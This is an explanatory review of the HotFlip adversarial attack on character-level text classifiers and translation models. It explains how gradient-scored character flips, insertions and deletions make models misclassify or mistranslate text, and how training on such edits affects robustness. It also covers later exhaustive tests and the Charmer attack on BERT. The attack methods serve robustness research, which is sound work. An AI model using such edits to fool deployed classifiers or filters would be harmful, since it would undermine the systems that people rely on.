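# Javid Ebrahimi's HotFlip adversarial training and its robustness claims

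## How HotFlip finds damaging edits, and why its speed matters for training

HotFlip is a method for finding small edits to a text, often a single changed letter, that cause a neural network to misclassify it. Javid Ebrahimi developed it as a doctoral student at the University of Oregon, with Anyi Rao, Daniel Lowd and Dejing Dou. In *HotFlip*, Ebrahimi, Rao and colleagues (2017) argued that the method could also be used for defence, because it is fast enough for a developer to generate new attacks while a model is still learning and train the model on them. They reported that models trained this way resist attack better and make fewer mistakes on ordinary text. The paper appeared in 2018 at ACL, the main conference on computational linguistics. Ebrahimi's dissertation, *Robustness of Neural Networks for Discrete Input* (2018), gives a longer account of the same work.

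### Text classifiers and adversarial examples

The networks classify texts, which in the main experiments are short news items from the AG News collection, sorted into World, Sports, Business and Sci/Tech. A character-level classifier takes in text as a sequence of characters. Each character is represented by a one-hot vector, a list with one slot for every character in the alphabet, with a 1 in that character's slot and 0 everywhere else. The alphabet includes digits and punctuation; the one in *Character-level Convolutional Networks for Text Classification* (2015) has 70 characters. Ebrahimi and colleagues adapted their network from the one in *Character-Aware Neural Language Models* by Kim, Jernite and colleagues (2015). The network's first layers combine the characters of each word into a numerical description of that word, a recurrent network then processes the words in order, and the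 output is a probability for each category.

Training such a network requires a measure of error, called the loss. Here the loss is the negative logarithm of the probability that the network assigns to the correct category, so it is close to zero when that probability is close to 1 and grows as the probability falls. The gradient of the loss is a list of slopes, each giving how fast the loss would change if one number in the computation changed slightly. Ordinary training reduces the loss by adjusting the network's parameters according to their slopes. The same calculation also gives slopes for the input, which an attacker can use to increase the loss.

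One of the paper's examples is a news item about Soweto, a South African township, marking its hundredth birthday "in a mood of optimisim" (the misspelling is in the original). The classifier labels it World, with 57% confidence. Changing "mood" to "mooP" switches the label to Sci/Tech, with 95% confidence, and raises the loss from about 0.56 to at least 3.0. A person would still take the item for world news, so the altered version is an adversarial example, meaning an input changed slightly so that a model gets it wrong but a person would not.

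HotFlip is a white-box attack, which means it uses the model's parameters and gradients. A black-box attack can only submit texts to the model and observe the output. White-box access is a strong assumption about an outside attacker, and the US standards agency NIST (2025) says the main reason to study such attacks is to test against the worst case. The assumption is not a problem for a developer who wants to harden a model, since the developer already has the parameters.

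### The search inside adversarial training

Adversarial training means training a model on adversarial examples generated against it as it learns. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, gave the idea its standard mathematical form, which for text looks like this:

$$\min_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{x' \in S(x)} J_\theta(x', y)\Big]$$

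Here $x$ is a text, $y$ its correct category, $\theta$ the model's parameters and $J$ the loss. $S(x)$ is the perturbation set, all the altered versions of $x$ that the attacker is allowed to use. The inner maximisation looks for the altered version with the highest loss, and the outer minimisation adjusts the parameters to lower the loss on it. Training therefore depends on how well the inner attack finds that version. If it misses the worst edit, the model trains on a milder one, and a low training loss doesn't rule out a worse edit. The attack also has to be repeated throughout training, because an edit that fooled the model earlier may not fool it after the parameters change.

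*Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) had already made adversarial training practical for images. Earlier attacks solved a slow optimisation problem for every image. The paper's method approximates the loss as a linear function of the pixels and shifts each pixel by a small fixed amount in the direction that raises the loss, which takes only one gradient computation.

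Small changes to pixel values work for images because the result is still a valid image. Adding 0.01 to a few entries of a one-hot vector, however, produces a vector that doesn't represent any character. In *Adversarial Training Methods for Semi-Supervised Text Classification*, Miyato, Dai and Goodfellow (2016) avoided this problem by adding the noise to word embeddings, the lists of numbers that represent words inside the network. Their models became more accurate, but, as Ebrahimi objected, noise on embeddings doesn't produce actual altered text.

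Trying every edit is also impractical. With $r$ changes to a text of $L$ characters and an alphabet of size $|V|$, there are $\binom{L}{r}|V|^r$ combinations to run through the model. For 200 characters and an alphabet of 70, that is 14,000 combinations for one change, and about 97.5 million for two and 450 billion for three.

### Scoring a flip

HotFlip keeps the straight-line approximation but applies it only to changes that lead to real text. Its basic edit is the flip, the replacement of one character by another. In one-hot terms, replacing character $a$ by character $b$ at position $i$ subtracts 1 from slot $a$ and adds 1 to slot $b$. Call that change $v$. The straight-line approximation of the loss is

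$$J(x+v) \approx J(x) + \nabla J(x)\cdot v$$

The dot product on the right multiplies each entry of the gradient by the matching entry of $v$ and adds up the results. Since $v$ is zero in all but two slots, only two terms survive:

$$J(x+v) - J(x) \approx \frac{\partial J}{\partial x_i^{(b)}} - \frac{\partial J}{\partial x_i^{(a)}}$$

So the estimated damage from a flip is the gradient entry for the new character minus the entry for the old one.

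A small case with invented numbers shows how this works. Take an alphabet of four characters and the last two letters of "mood", and suppose the gradient entries are these:

| Letter now in place | d | o | P | t |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| third letter, "o" | 0.1 | −0.4 | 0.3 | 0.0 |
| fourth letter, "d" | 0.2 | −0.3 | 1.1 | 0.5 |

Changing the final "d" to "P" scores 1.1 − 0.2 = 0.9, the highest of any available edit. Changing it to "t" scores 0.3, and to "o" scores −0.5, which should help the classifier. Changing the third letter from "o" to "P" scores 0.3 − (−0.4) = 0.7. This edit scores higher than "d" to "t", even though the entry for "P" is smaller than the entry for "t" (0.3 against 0.5), because removing the "o" already raises the loss.

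One forward pass (running the text through the model) and one backward pass (computing the gradient) fill in the whole table, including the entries for characters that do not occur in the text. Software normally fetches a character's embedding by looking up a row in an embedding table, but a gradient can't be computed through a lookup. *ADAPT* (2026), a paper on interpreting language models, explains that multiplying the character's one-hot vector by the embedding table gives the same row and allows a gradient to be computed, even for absent characters. It credits this method to HotFlip.

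The score is only an estimate, because a flip is a full jump from 0 to 1 and the loss can curve considerably over that distance. In the Soweto item, changing "township" to "townshiq" only lowered the classifier's confidence in World to 52%. Ebrahimi later compared estimated and actual increases in loss for a German-to-English translation model and found a rank correlation of 0.61, which is high enough to rank candidates but too low to rely on any single score. Greedy Coordinate Gradient, a 2023 method for optimising prompts to language models, uses the gradient only to shortlist candidates, as *ADAPT* describes it, and then runs the model on each one to get the true loss.

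HotFlip treats insertions and deletions as chains of flips. Inserting "!" into "past" to get "pas!t" takes two flips, because "!" replaces the "t" and "t" replaces the blank after it. Deleting the first letter of "ships" takes five, because every later letter shifts left. To score an edit, Ebrahimi and colleagues added up the scores of its flips and divided the sum by $\sqrt{2N}$, the length of the change vector for a chain of $N$ flips, so that longer chains would not score higher just because they contain more flips. The sums make insertions and deletions up to $n$ times slower to generate than flips, where $n$ is the maximum word length. They also caused fewer errors. On news items of up to 25 words, Ebrahimi found that flips turned 99.39% of correct classifications into errors, with 3.64 changes on average. Insertions did so for 82.92% and deletions for 79.26%, and both needed more changes.

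### Beam search and its cost

When one flip is not enough, the simplest approach is a greedy search, which makes the best flip, recomputes the gradient and repeats. HotFlip's stronger version is a beam search, which keeps the $b$ best partly edited texts at each step, where $b$ is the beam width. It computes a gradient for each text, scores all their possible flips and keeps the $b$ candidates with the highest total scores. It stops when the classifier gets the text wrong or when the budget of $r$ edits runs out.

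With a beam of width $b$ and a budget of $r$ edits, HotFlip's gradient-based beam search takes $O(br)$ forward passes and as many backward passes. A beam search that measured the true loss would have to run the model on every possible flip of every text in the beam, which takes $O(brL|V|)$ queries for a text of $L$ characters and an alphabet $V$. For a beam of 10, a budget of 20 edits, a text of 200 characters and an alphabet of 70, the gradient version needs about 200 passes in each direction, while the exact version needs 2.8 million queries.

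Ebrahimi and colleagues timed the gradient search against an exact search on 100 texts averaging 44 characters, with a beam of 10 for the gradient search and 5 for the exact one. Both fooled the classifier every time. The exact search found better edits, needing only one change for 59% of the texts, against 34% for the gradient search, which used about one extra flip on average. But the exact search took 10.3 seconds for a one-change success, while the gradient search took 0.11. Ebrahimi put the overall speedup at 90 times, or 400 times with the gradient beam cut to 5, though the smaller beam caused a few failures.

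This difference in time grows during training, which can require millions of attacks. AG News has 120,000 training items. Ebrahimi and colleagues set aside a tenth of them for tuning and trained on the rest for up to 25 rounds. Attacking every remaining item in all 25 rounds would take 2.7 million attacks. Run one after another, these would take more than ten months at 10.3 seconds each, or about three and a half days at 0.11 seconds each. Both estimates are low because they assume short texts that need only one edit. For training, the researchers used a still faster one-shot attack, which makes all its edits at once from a single gradient computation.

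Computing time still limits which attacks a developer can train on. Abad Rocamora, Schlarmann and colleagues (2025), in *Robustness in Both Domains*, wanted to make the text half of CLIP, a model that links pictures with captions, more robust. Charmer, a strong character-level attack that tests candidate edits by running the model on them, took 118 seconds per batch of 128 sentences in its thorough setting and 15 in its quickest. Their replacement, which tries a fixed number of random candidates, took about 3. At least in this experiment, training with the replacement worked almost as well. The models' adversarial accuracy on AG News (the share of test inputs still classified correctly after one particular attack) was 60.2% with thorough Charmer and 59.8% with the replacement.

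### What the attack did to undefended models

Ebrahimi and colleagues tested the beam search on an AG News classifier with no special training, letting the search change at most 10% of the characters and at most one per word. They also barred any edit that produced another word in the vocabulary, since it could change the meaning. The attack success rate, the share of attempted attacks that cause a misclassification, was above 90% even when they counted only misclassifications made with at least 0.9 confidence. The attack changed an average of 4.1% of the characters at a confidence threshold of 0.5 and 5.28% at a threshold of 0.9.

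The same number of random changes succeeded 2.7% of the time, and a beam search guided by random numbers instead of gradients reached only 6.2%, so typos alone do not explain HotFlip's success. Part of the explanation is how the network builds words from letters. When "local" was changed to "loral", the network's internal representation of the word was closest to those of "moral" and "coral". The edits were also specific to the model under attack. When Ebrahimi gave the successful ones to a character-level classifier of a different design, its error rate rose only from 9.07% to 12.20%, while random changes raised it to 9.63%.

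Human readers determine whether the altered texts count as adversarial examples. The researchers took 600 news items that the classifier had labelled correctly, altered half of them so that it mislabelled them, and had at least three crowd workers label each item. The workers' median accuracy was 87.49% on the clean items and 85.71% on the altered ones. Ebrahimi traced most of their mistakes to items that were ambiguous to begin with. In one exception, the edits had garbled "PC museum" so badly that the remaining clue was a sale on eBay, and every worker chose Business.

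Whole words proved much harder to attack. The same flip score works for words, with the vocabulary replacing the alphabet, but a high-scoring replacement can easily reverse a sentence's meaning, and then the classifier is right to change its answer. Ebrahimi and colleagues therefore allowed only replacements with a similar embedding and the same part of speech, and left common function words alone. Under these rules, they found 41 adversarial examples on the Stanford Sentiment Treebank (SST), a set of sentences from film reviews. That was 2% of the test sentences that the classifier had labelled correctly. In one example, replacing "clever" with "deft" changed the classifier's label from negative to positive. Abad Rocamora and colleagues later kept to character edits because word replacements can change meaning, citing a 2023 word-level attack whose developers found that 56.5% of its edits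 did so.

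## What Ebrahimi and co-authors reported about training on HotFlip examples

To test HotFlip as a defence, Ebrahimi and colleagues trained the same kind of AG News classifier that they had attacked. They added texts altered by HotFlip to the batches, the small groups of texts that the model learns from at each step. The model learned from both original and altered texts, whereas the formula of Mądry and colleagues uses only the worst altered versions.

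### The training recipe

The inner attack was a much simplified HotFlip. It used only flips, leaving out insertions and deletions, and did without the beam search. For each text, the researchers computed the gradient once, ranked the possible flips by score and applied the top $r$ of them at the same time:

$$x' = x + v_1 + v_2 + \dots + v_r$$

Here $v_1$ to $v_r$ are the highest-scoring flips, all scored at the original text $x$. The researchers set $r$ to 20% of the number of characters, so a 200-character text received 40 flips using one forward and one backward pass. A beam search of width 10 would need about 400 passes in each direction for the same number of flips.

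This speed makes the attack weaker. A beam search accounts for earlier flips when choosing each new one, but this method chooses all 40 using scores computed before any flips are made. If two flips damage the same word, for instance, both may score well even though the second adds little to the first.

The larger budget may partly make up for this, since 20% is twice what the researchers allowed the beam search in their attack experiments. But they chose 20% based on the model's accuracy on the development set (the tenth of the training data they had set aside), not its resistance to attack. In the dissertation, Ebrahimi reported that adversarial training took three to four times as long as ordinary training.

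The researchers returned to the beam search for the final test but again allowed only flips. The results therefore don't show whether the trained model also resisted insertions and deletions, each of which had fooled the undefended classifier on about four in five short news items. This omission may also matter for everyday typing errors. In *Training on Synthetic Noise Improves Robustness to Natural Noise in Machine Translation* (2019), translation models were trained on a mix of four kinds of random edit, and insertions and deletions contributed most to their handling of real spelling mistakes. Unlike flips, these edits change a word's length and the distances between its letters.

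### Results on news classification

The researchers compared HotFlip training with ordinary training and with two other ways of altering the training texts. One was the embedding noise of Miyato and colleagues, which they adapted from words to characters. The other replaced characters at random with others from the alphabet, without using the model's gradients.

The first two columns of figures below are the results that Ebrahimi and colleagues reported. The last column is a calculation from them.

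| Training method | Error on clean text | Attack success rate | Implied accuracy under attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 8.27% | 98.16% | 1.7% |
| Random character edits | 8.60% | 95.63% | 4.0% |
| Embedding noise | 8.03% | 87.43% | 11.6% |
| HotFlip | 7.65% | 69.32% | 28.3% |

The calculation assumes that the success rate counts only texts that the model classified correctly before the attack. The HotFlip-trained model classified 92.35% of clean texts correctly, and 30.68% of those were still classified correctly under attack, which is about 28% of all texts. The same calculation gives about 2% for the ordinary model. Ebrahimi also calls the 69.32% success rate the model's "error", which could mean that it covers all test texts. The two accuracies would then be 30.7% and 1.8%, so the assumption makes little difference.

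HotFlip training thus protected roughly a quarter of the test texts from an attack that had fooled the ordinary model almost every time. The attack still succeeded in more than two thirds of its attempts, though Ebrahimi found that the beam search needed more flips to fool the trained model. Because a beam search can miss damaging edits, 28% is only an upper limit on the model's robust accuracy, the share of texts it would classify correctly under every allowed alteration.

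Random edits helped very little by comparison, although they too exposed the model to misspelled text. Miyato and colleagues, who studied embedding noise, give a reason. In a high-dimensional space, a random change is usually almost at right angles to the gradient, so it barely raises the loss and gives the model little to learn from. In their experiments on film reviews, noise in the direction of the gradient always beat comparable random noise.

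Miyato and colleagues proposed embedding noise only as regularisation, a way to stop a model from fitting its training data too closely, and not as a defence. They noted that an attacker presumably can't reach the embedding layer. It is therefore not very surprising that training on real flips protected against flips better than embedding noise did. The comparison on clean text is more informative, because embedding noise was supposed to help there, yet HotFlip training still gave a slightly lower error (7.65% against 8.03%).

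### The gain on clean text

If a defence also makes the model more accurate, a developer might use it even without expecting an attack. But the Oregon group cited work on images in which training only on adversarial examples made models more robust but slightly less accurate on clean inputs. HotFlip training kept the clean texts in every batch, which may have helped it avoid that loss.

The gain was small, however. Error fell by 0.62 percentage points, from 8.27% to 7.65%, or about 47 of the 7,600 items in the AG News test set. At that size, chance alone gives each error rate a standard error of about 0.3 points. The improvement could well be real, particularly since embedding noise also lowered the error, but one result on one dataset is weak evidence for a general claim. Ebrahimi rightly stresses in his dissertation that the method's superiority is "much more pronounced in explicitly adversarial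 settings".

The researchers conceded that the trained model's error under attack was "still beyond an acceptable rate". They attributed this to testing with a beam search, which was strictly stronger than the one-shot attack used in training. They noted that the same thing happens with images, where the strongest attacks are too slow to train on but can break models trained on weaker ones. This explanation is plausible, but the experiment can't confirm it because it didn't include a model trained against the beam search. Some of the weakness might have remained even with a better attack in training.

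### Training translation models

Later in 2018, the group returned to adversarial training in *On Adversarial Examples for Character-Level Neural Machine Translation* (Ebrahimi, Lowd and Dou, 2018), training models to translate transcripts of TED talks from French, German and Czech into English. This time the attack used during training included insertions, deletions and swaps of neighbouring letters as well as flips. It was also faster because it chose the best edit for each word separately and altered every word at once, rather than ranking all the edits in a text together. Training took only three times as long as normal.

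The attack still relied on a linear estimate of the loss. In this study, the estimated and true increases in loss had a rank correlation of 0.61, and the estimates varied less than the true values.

The researchers also tried to make the edits resemble human mistakes by using the four kinds of edit in the proportions they found in collections of real spelling errors. Between 64% (Czech) and 80% (German) of the real errors fitted one of the four kinds.

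They measured the results in BLEU, a standard score for machine translation that runs from 0 to 100, with higher being better. BLEU counts how many words and short sequences of words the output shares with a human translation, and penalises output that is too short.

Several of the test conditions came from Belinkov and Bisk (2017), in *Synthetic and Natural Noise Both Break Neural Machine Translation*. Their "natural" noise replaces words with misspellings that people have actually made, their keyboard noise replaces one letter per word with a neighbouring key, and their scrambling puts all the letters of a word in random order ("noise" might become "iones"). These are the German results:

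| Training data | Clean | Natural errors | Keyboard errors | Scrambled words | Random edits | Gradient-chosen edits |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean text only | 31.81 | 17.24 | 10.36 | 4.20 | 6.78 | 5.50 |
| Random edits | 28.27 | 20.22 | 23.84 | 6.29 | 27.35 | 10.79 |
| Gradient-chosen edits | 31.81 | 21.72 | 26.23 | 7.75 | 27.38 | 26.51 |
| Scrambled, keyboard and natural errors | 29.22 | 29.78 | 27.83 | 28.88 | 10.30 | 6.14 |
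| Gradient-chosen edits, scrambled words and natural errors | 31.54 | 31.11 | 23.91 | 28.95 | 26.38 | 25.06 |

Training on gradient-chosen edits raised the score under attack from 5.50 to 26.51, with no change on clean text. The resulting model also handled random edits of the same four kinds as well as a model trained on those random edits (27.38 versus 27.35). But the model trained on random edits scored only 10.79 on gradient-chosen ones. This supports the researchers' argument that harder examples prepare a model for easier ones.

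The results on scrambled words show a limit to that argument. The model trained on gradient-chosen edits scored only 7.75 on them, not much above the ordinary model's 4.20. It had learned to handle about one edit per word, and scrambling can move every letter. Only the models trained on scrambled words handled them well. Natural errors fall somewhere in between, with an improvement from 17.24 to 21.72. Training on natural errors raised that score to 32.14 but lowered the clean score to 24.89.

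The 26.51 is also weaker evidence of robustness than the classification result, because Ebrahimi and colleagues tested the translation model with the same one-shot attack, and the same mix of edits, that they had used in training. In the classification experiment, they tested with a beam search that the model had not been trained against. The translation score therefore shows that the model learned to resist the attack it was trained on, but not how it would fare against a more careful search.

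The low starting score of 5.50 is also little evidence of the attack's strength, because altering every word is enough to ruin a translation even without gradients. Random swaps brought the undefended German model down to 4.74, slightly lower than the 4.94 from gradient-chosen swaps. The researchers argued that such untargeted attacks are a poor way to compare attackers on such a fragile system, and suggested attacks with a specific goal instead.

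Ebrahimi and co-authors built two kinds of attack that target a chosen word in a translation. One removes the word, and the other replaces it with a different word. For example, they changed "therapist" to "psychopath" in the English output by garbling the German "Psychotherapeut". To remove a word from a German sentence's translation, the gradient-based attack changed 1.9 characters on average, compared with 6.5 for random edits. But they tested the adversarially trained models only against untargeted attacks, so we don't know whether training would have prevented a mistake like the "psychopath" translation.

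A difference in testing also complicates comparisons between the table's rows. For models trained on random noise, the researchers added that noise to the test sentences before running the gradient-based attack. They considered this fair because it matched each model's training data. But these models then had to translate text that had been altered twice, which may explain part of their low scores in the last column.

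### Later evidence on clean accuracy

In a December 2018 dissertation that combines the classification and translation experiments, Ebrahimi concludes that adversarial training made the models for both tasks more robust and improved their performance on unseen clean text. The translation scores give little support to the claim about clean text. Training on gradient-chosen edits did not change the clean German score and slightly lowered the other two, from 37.54 to 37.15 for French and from 26.44 to 25.53 for Czech. Only the French model trained on the broader mixture scored higher on clean text than its ordinarily trained counterpart, at 37.81. Here too, the researchers found that they needed to keep clean text in the training data to get a good clean score.

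In the last chapter, Ebrahimi wrote that this line of work still lacked a provable guarantee of how a language model performs under attack. Methods for proving such guarantees existed for some image classifiers, but they covered only simple kinds of network layer. They did not yet cover attention, the mechanism most language models depend on to weigh different parts of a text.

Ebrahimi, by then at Visa Research, returned to clean accuracy in *How Does Adversarial Fine-Tuning Benefit BERT?* (Ebrahimi, Yang and Zhang, 2021). The three studied BERT, a language model that Google had trained on large amounts of text and that developers can fine-tune, or train further, for a particular task. Their adversarial training added noise to embeddings, as Miyato and colleagues had done, and did not use flips. They described such training as a way to improve generalisation rather than to resist attacks.

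Adversarial training did not make the classifiers more accurate. On the AG News development set, ordinary fine-tuning reached 94.34% accuracy. Adversarial fine-tuning reached 94.05% when the researchers computed the noise in one step and 93.72% when they refined it over 20 steps. Across four datasets and both versions of the noise, adversarial training gave higher accuracy in only one of eight comparisons.

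The benefit they did find was that adversarial training helped BERT retain its knowledge of grammar, which fine-tuning for a narrow task tends to erode. One test measures whether the model prefers a pronoun that agrees with the noun it refers to. BERT scored 95.26% before fine-tuning. After fine-tuning on AG News, it scored 65.00% with ordinary training and 90.68% with adversarial training. The researchers' explanation is that ordinary fine-tuning lets a few telling words dominate the model's representation of a sentence, while adversarial training spreads the influence more evenly.

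The size of that effect is uncertain, because Ebrahimi and colleagues chose the strength of the noise using test sentences from the same collection. On a second collection, the gap in pronoun agreement after training on AG News was much smaller, 95.02% against 98.08%. Choosing the noise by grammar may also have lowered the models' classification accuracy. The training also differed from the HotFlip recipe in that it used only the noisy versions of the texts, without the clean ones.

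## How the robustness gains fared under stronger searches

The 28% accuracy that the HotFlip-trained news classifier kept under a beam search is an upper limit on its robust accuracy. Finding the true figure by testing requires running the model on every allowed edit, which is practical only when the allowed edits are few. Two research groups have since done this for other classifiers trained with HotFlip.

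### Adversarial accuracy and robust accuracy

Adversarial accuracy depends on one particular attack, whereas robust accuracy covers the whole perturbation set. Suppose there are $n$ test texts $x_i$ with correct categories $y_i$, and an attack $A$ that picks one altered version $A(x_i)$ from the perturbation set $S(x_i)$. For a classifier $f$,

$$\text{adversarial accuracy} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \mathbf{1}\big[f(A(x_i)) = y_i\big]$$

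$$\text{robust accuracy} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \mathbf{1}\big[f(x') = y_i \text{ for every } x' \in S(x_i)\big]$$

where $\mathbf{1}[\cdot]$ is 1 if the condition holds and 0 otherwise. Any text that counts towards robust accuracy also counts towards adversarial accuracy, because the attack's choice is one of the versions that the model gets right. The reverse doesn't hold, since the attack may pick a harmless edit and miss a damaging one. Adversarial accuracy can therefore overstate robust accuracy but never understate it.

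The same is not true of an improvement in accuracy. Call the difference between the two accuracies the gap. Then

$$\text{true gain} = \text{apparent gain} - (\text{gap after training} - \text{gap before training})$$

If the attack misses more adversarial examples on the ordinary model than on the trained one, the true gain is larger than the apparent one. In the original experiment, the difference could be at most about 2 points, because the beam search had already cut the ordinary model's accuracy to about 2%. The true gain therefore can't be much above the apparent 27 points, but it could be far below if the search missed many adversarial examples on the trained model. There appears to be no published retest of that classifier, so the evidence has to come from other networks.

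### Trying every edit

Huang, Stanforth and colleagues (2019) ran the first of these tests at DeepMind, in *Achieving Verified Robustness to Symbol Substitutions via Interval Bound Propagation*. They were mainly interested in proving robustness, but they also trained classifiers with HotFlip as the inner attack for comparison. These were small convolutional networks, which slide filters along the text, and they lacked the recurrent layers of the original classifier. Training gave equal weight to the original and altered texts. The team used AG News and the film-review sentences of SST, and for SST they trained one model that reads characters and another that reads words.

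The perturbation set was kept small so that every altered version of a text could be tested. Each character had only one permitted replacement, a neighbouring key on an American keyboard, and words could change only to listed synonyms. The attacker could make up to three edits on SST and two on AG News. A text with $n$ replaceable characters has $n$ versions with one edit, $n(n-1)/2$ with two and $n(n-1)(n-2)/6$ with three. The sentence "you 've seen them a million times ." has 26 letters, which gives 26 + 325 + 2,600 = 2,951 altered versions. The longest SST sentence had about 1.4 million. Allowing any character from a 70-character alphabet, as in the original HotFlip, would have raised that to about 465 billion.

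The accuracies below are from Huang and colleagues, and the gains, in percentage points, are calculated from them.

| Test | Accuracy against HotFlip, ordinary → HotFlip training | Apparent gain | Robust accuracy, ordinary → HotFlip training | True gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST characters | 36.5% → 74.9% | 38.4 | 10.3% → 25.8% | 15.5 |
| SST words | 71.3% → 76.8% | 5.5 | 69.8% → 74.6% | 4.8 |
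| AG News characters | 75.4% → 85.5% | 10.1 | 65.1% → 81.6% | 16.5 |

HotFlip training made all three models more robust. Training on random edits from the same perturbation set helped less, raising robust accuracy by 3.4, 1.8 and 6.9 points. This supports the original finding that edits chosen with the gradient are more useful for training than random ones.

Accuracy against HotFlip was a poor measure of how much robustness the models gained from adversarial training. By that measure, the trained SST character model withstood attacks on three quarters of the sentences, but the true figure was about one quarter. Training had widened the gap between the two figures from 26 to 49 points, which means much of what the model learned was to resist the particular edits that HotFlip finds. On AG News, the gap shrank from 10 points to 4, so the true gain was larger than the apparent one.

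### What HotFlip missed

Huang and colleagues linked the size of the gap to the size of the perturbation set. At first sight AG News doesn't fit, because its gap after training was only 4 points even though some items had 260,282 altered versions. However, few AG News items had any damaging edit to miss. A fairer measure is the share of vulnerable texts that HotFlip failed to break, where a vulnerable text is one that the model gets right unaltered but wrong after some allowed edit. The published accuracies give these shares, on the assumption that the attack never turned a wrong answer into a right one:

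| Test | Most versions of a single text | Missed, ordinary model | Missed, HotFlip-trained model |
|---|---|---|---|
| SST words | 5,136 | 10% | 21% |
| AG News characters | 260,282 | 42% | 44% |
| SST characters | 1,436,026 | 38% | 92% |

For the trained models, HotFlip missed more as the number of versions grew. Three tests are too few to establish a rule, but the pattern fits the explanation. HotFlip also missed a larger share of vulnerable texts after training than before, though only slightly larger on AG News.

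Size can't be the whole explanation, because some of the missed edits were very simple. In the "million times" sentence, changing "seen" to "sern" switched the classifier's answer from negative to positive. Running the model on all 26 possible single edits would have found this one. HotFlip presumably missed it because its linear estimate of the loss ranked other edits higher.

### Insertions, deletions and swaps

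Ebrahimi and colleagues trained and tested their news classifier only on flips. Zhang, Albarghouthi and D'Antoni (2020), in *Robustness to Programmable String Transformations via Augmented Abstract Training*, included other edits and again tried every combination. On AG News, they allowed up to two neighbouring-key replacements, along with up to two swaps of adjacent characters, two deletions or two insertions. They limited the edits to the first 30 or 35 characters of each text. Allowing even four deletions and one replacement anywhere in a 300-character text would produce 20 billion versions.

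HotFlip training on these same edits raised robust accuracy on AG News by 20 to 25 points, to between 82.6% and 84.9%. On SST, the gains were 9 to 12 points at the character level and 4 to 9 at the word level, where the attacker could replace words with synonyms, delete common function words or repeat words. HotFlip training therefore helps against edits other than flips, at least when the inner attack includes them. The AG News scores might be lower if the attacker could edit the whole text.

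The true gains again differed from the apparent ones. They were larger in all three AG News tests and smaller in all six SST tests. With deletions on AG News, for instance, accuracy against HotFlip rose from 79.0% to 84.9%, while robust accuracy rose from 62.5% to 82.7%. Random edits did almost as well as HotFlip in some of the SST tests and slightly better in one, with inserted characters (33.8% against 33.4%).

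### Accuracy on unaltered text

Both studies also provide evidence on whether HotFlip training makes a model more accurate on ordinary text. Huang and colleagues found that clean accuracy rose from 89.5% to 90.5% on AG News, barely changed on word-level SST (84.8% to 85.0%) and fell on character-level SST (79.8% to 79.0%). The AG News gain amounts to about 76 more correct classifications out of 7,600 test items, somewhat more than in the original experiment on the same dataset.

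Zhang and colleagues found instead that clean accuracy fell in all nine of their comparisons. In the three on AG News, it fell from 87.5% to between 85.8% and 86.8%. The largest fall was from 77.0% to 71.4%, for the character-level SST model with swaps. The nine comparisons share only three ordinary models, so they are not nine independent results, but they make it hard to defend the claim that adversarial training generally improves clean accuracy. Even on AG News, the gain seems to depend on the network, the edits and the training set-up.

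### Would a stronger inner attack help?

Jia, Raghunathan and colleagues (2019), in *Certified Robustness to Adversarial Word Substitutions*, blamed the weakness of HotFlip training on running time. They wrote that Ebrahimi's group could use only a fast heuristic attack during training, so a more computationally intensive search still fooled the models afterwards. Ebrahimi's group had given much the same explanation for their results. Jia and colleagues left adversarial training out of their own experiments because they thought running a search at every training step would be "prohibitively slow".

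Their perturbation set was much larger than the sets the other two groups tested exhaustively. An attacker could replace every word of a film review with a similar word, which gave the median review $10^{31}$ versions. They attacked their models with a genetic algorithm, which keeps a population of altered texts and repeatedly changes and combines them. Attacking 1,000 reviews took more than three hours, or about 11 seconds each, which is too slow for training.

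The objection is less convincing for HotFlip's one-shot attack. Training with it took three to four times as long as normal, close to the two to four times that Jia and colleagues reported for the certified method they used instead. Huang and colleagues showed that HotFlip training was feasible, though with small networks and few edits. Random edits gave less than half the benefit of HotFlip training in all three DeepMind tests, so the random word replacements that Jia and colleagues tested are a poor substitute.

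Their point about the weak inner attack has better support. Zhang and colleagues also built a hybrid training method that used HotFlip for some kinds of edit and interval bounds (covered in the next section) for the rest. When they replaced HotFlip with an exhaustive search and kept the interval bounds unchanged, robust accuracy rose in all nine tests, by 10 to 14 points on character-level SST but by at most one point on AG News.

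### Newer attacks and larger models

Later researchers have mostly studied pretrained language models such as BERT. Their experiments show how adversarial training for text has developed, but don't include the original HotFlip classifier.

*Revisiting Character-level Adversarial Attacks for Language Models* (Abad Rocamora, Wu and colleagues, 2024) introduced the Charmer attack, which later proved slow for training CLIP. Charmer puts a blank in each position of a text, then tries every character in the 20 positions where the blank raised the loss most. It succeeded every time against a BERT model that classifies SST sentences, using 1.5 edits on average.

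The researchers used Charmer to test two defences against typos. One, by Pruthi, Dhingra and Lipton, is a spelling corrector that repairs the text before the classifier reads it. The other, by Jones and colleagues, gives similarly spelled words the same code, so that many typos make no difference. Both had been tested against attackers who could change only lowercase letters, could not change the first or last letter of a word or edit words shorter than four letters, and could edit each word only once.

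Under these rules, Charmer's success rate was 70% against the corrector and 0.96% against the shared codes. Without them, it was 100% against both. Lifting only the lowercase rule, and so allowing characters such as spaces and punctuation, raised the success rate against the shared codes from 0.96% to 98.09%. The weakness here was that the perturbation set left out edits a real attacker could easily make, whereas in HotFlip training the search missed damaging edits inside the perturbation set.

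Abad Rocamora and colleagues also used Charmer to generate adversarial examples while training BERT, with one edit per text. This cut the success rate of one-edit attacks from 64.0% to 20.3%. If that rate counts only texts that the model first classified correctly, adversarial accuracy rose from about 33% to 69%. Because they used Charmer for both training and testing, the result may somewhat overstate the model's robustness. With only one edit, though, a better search has less room to improve on Charmer. On an undefended model, they found that trying more than 20 positions added little.

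Adversarial training lowered clean accuracy from 92.4% to 87.2%, a much larger loss than in most of the HotFlip experiments. It also gave no protection against word substitutions, which still succeeded 95% of the time. Training against a word-level attack instead lowered that rate to 71%, but it reduced clean accuracy to 80.9% and did not improve resistance to character edits.

The inner attack that Abad Rocamora and colleagues used for CLIP in 2025 takes less computation. It tries a blank in 50 random positions, picks the one where the loss is highest, and then tries 50 random characters there. Training with this attack raised accuracy on AG News under a one-edit Charmer attack from 44.5% to 63.3%. As in the original HotFlip experiment, the test attack was stronger than the training attack, so the improvement extended beyond the attack used in training. Training on purely random edits raised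 accuracy by 9.9 points, more than half of that improvement, while random edits had barely helped the HotFlip classifier. This is probably because random sampling covers the set of possible single edits much better than a set that allows changes to a tenth of the text.

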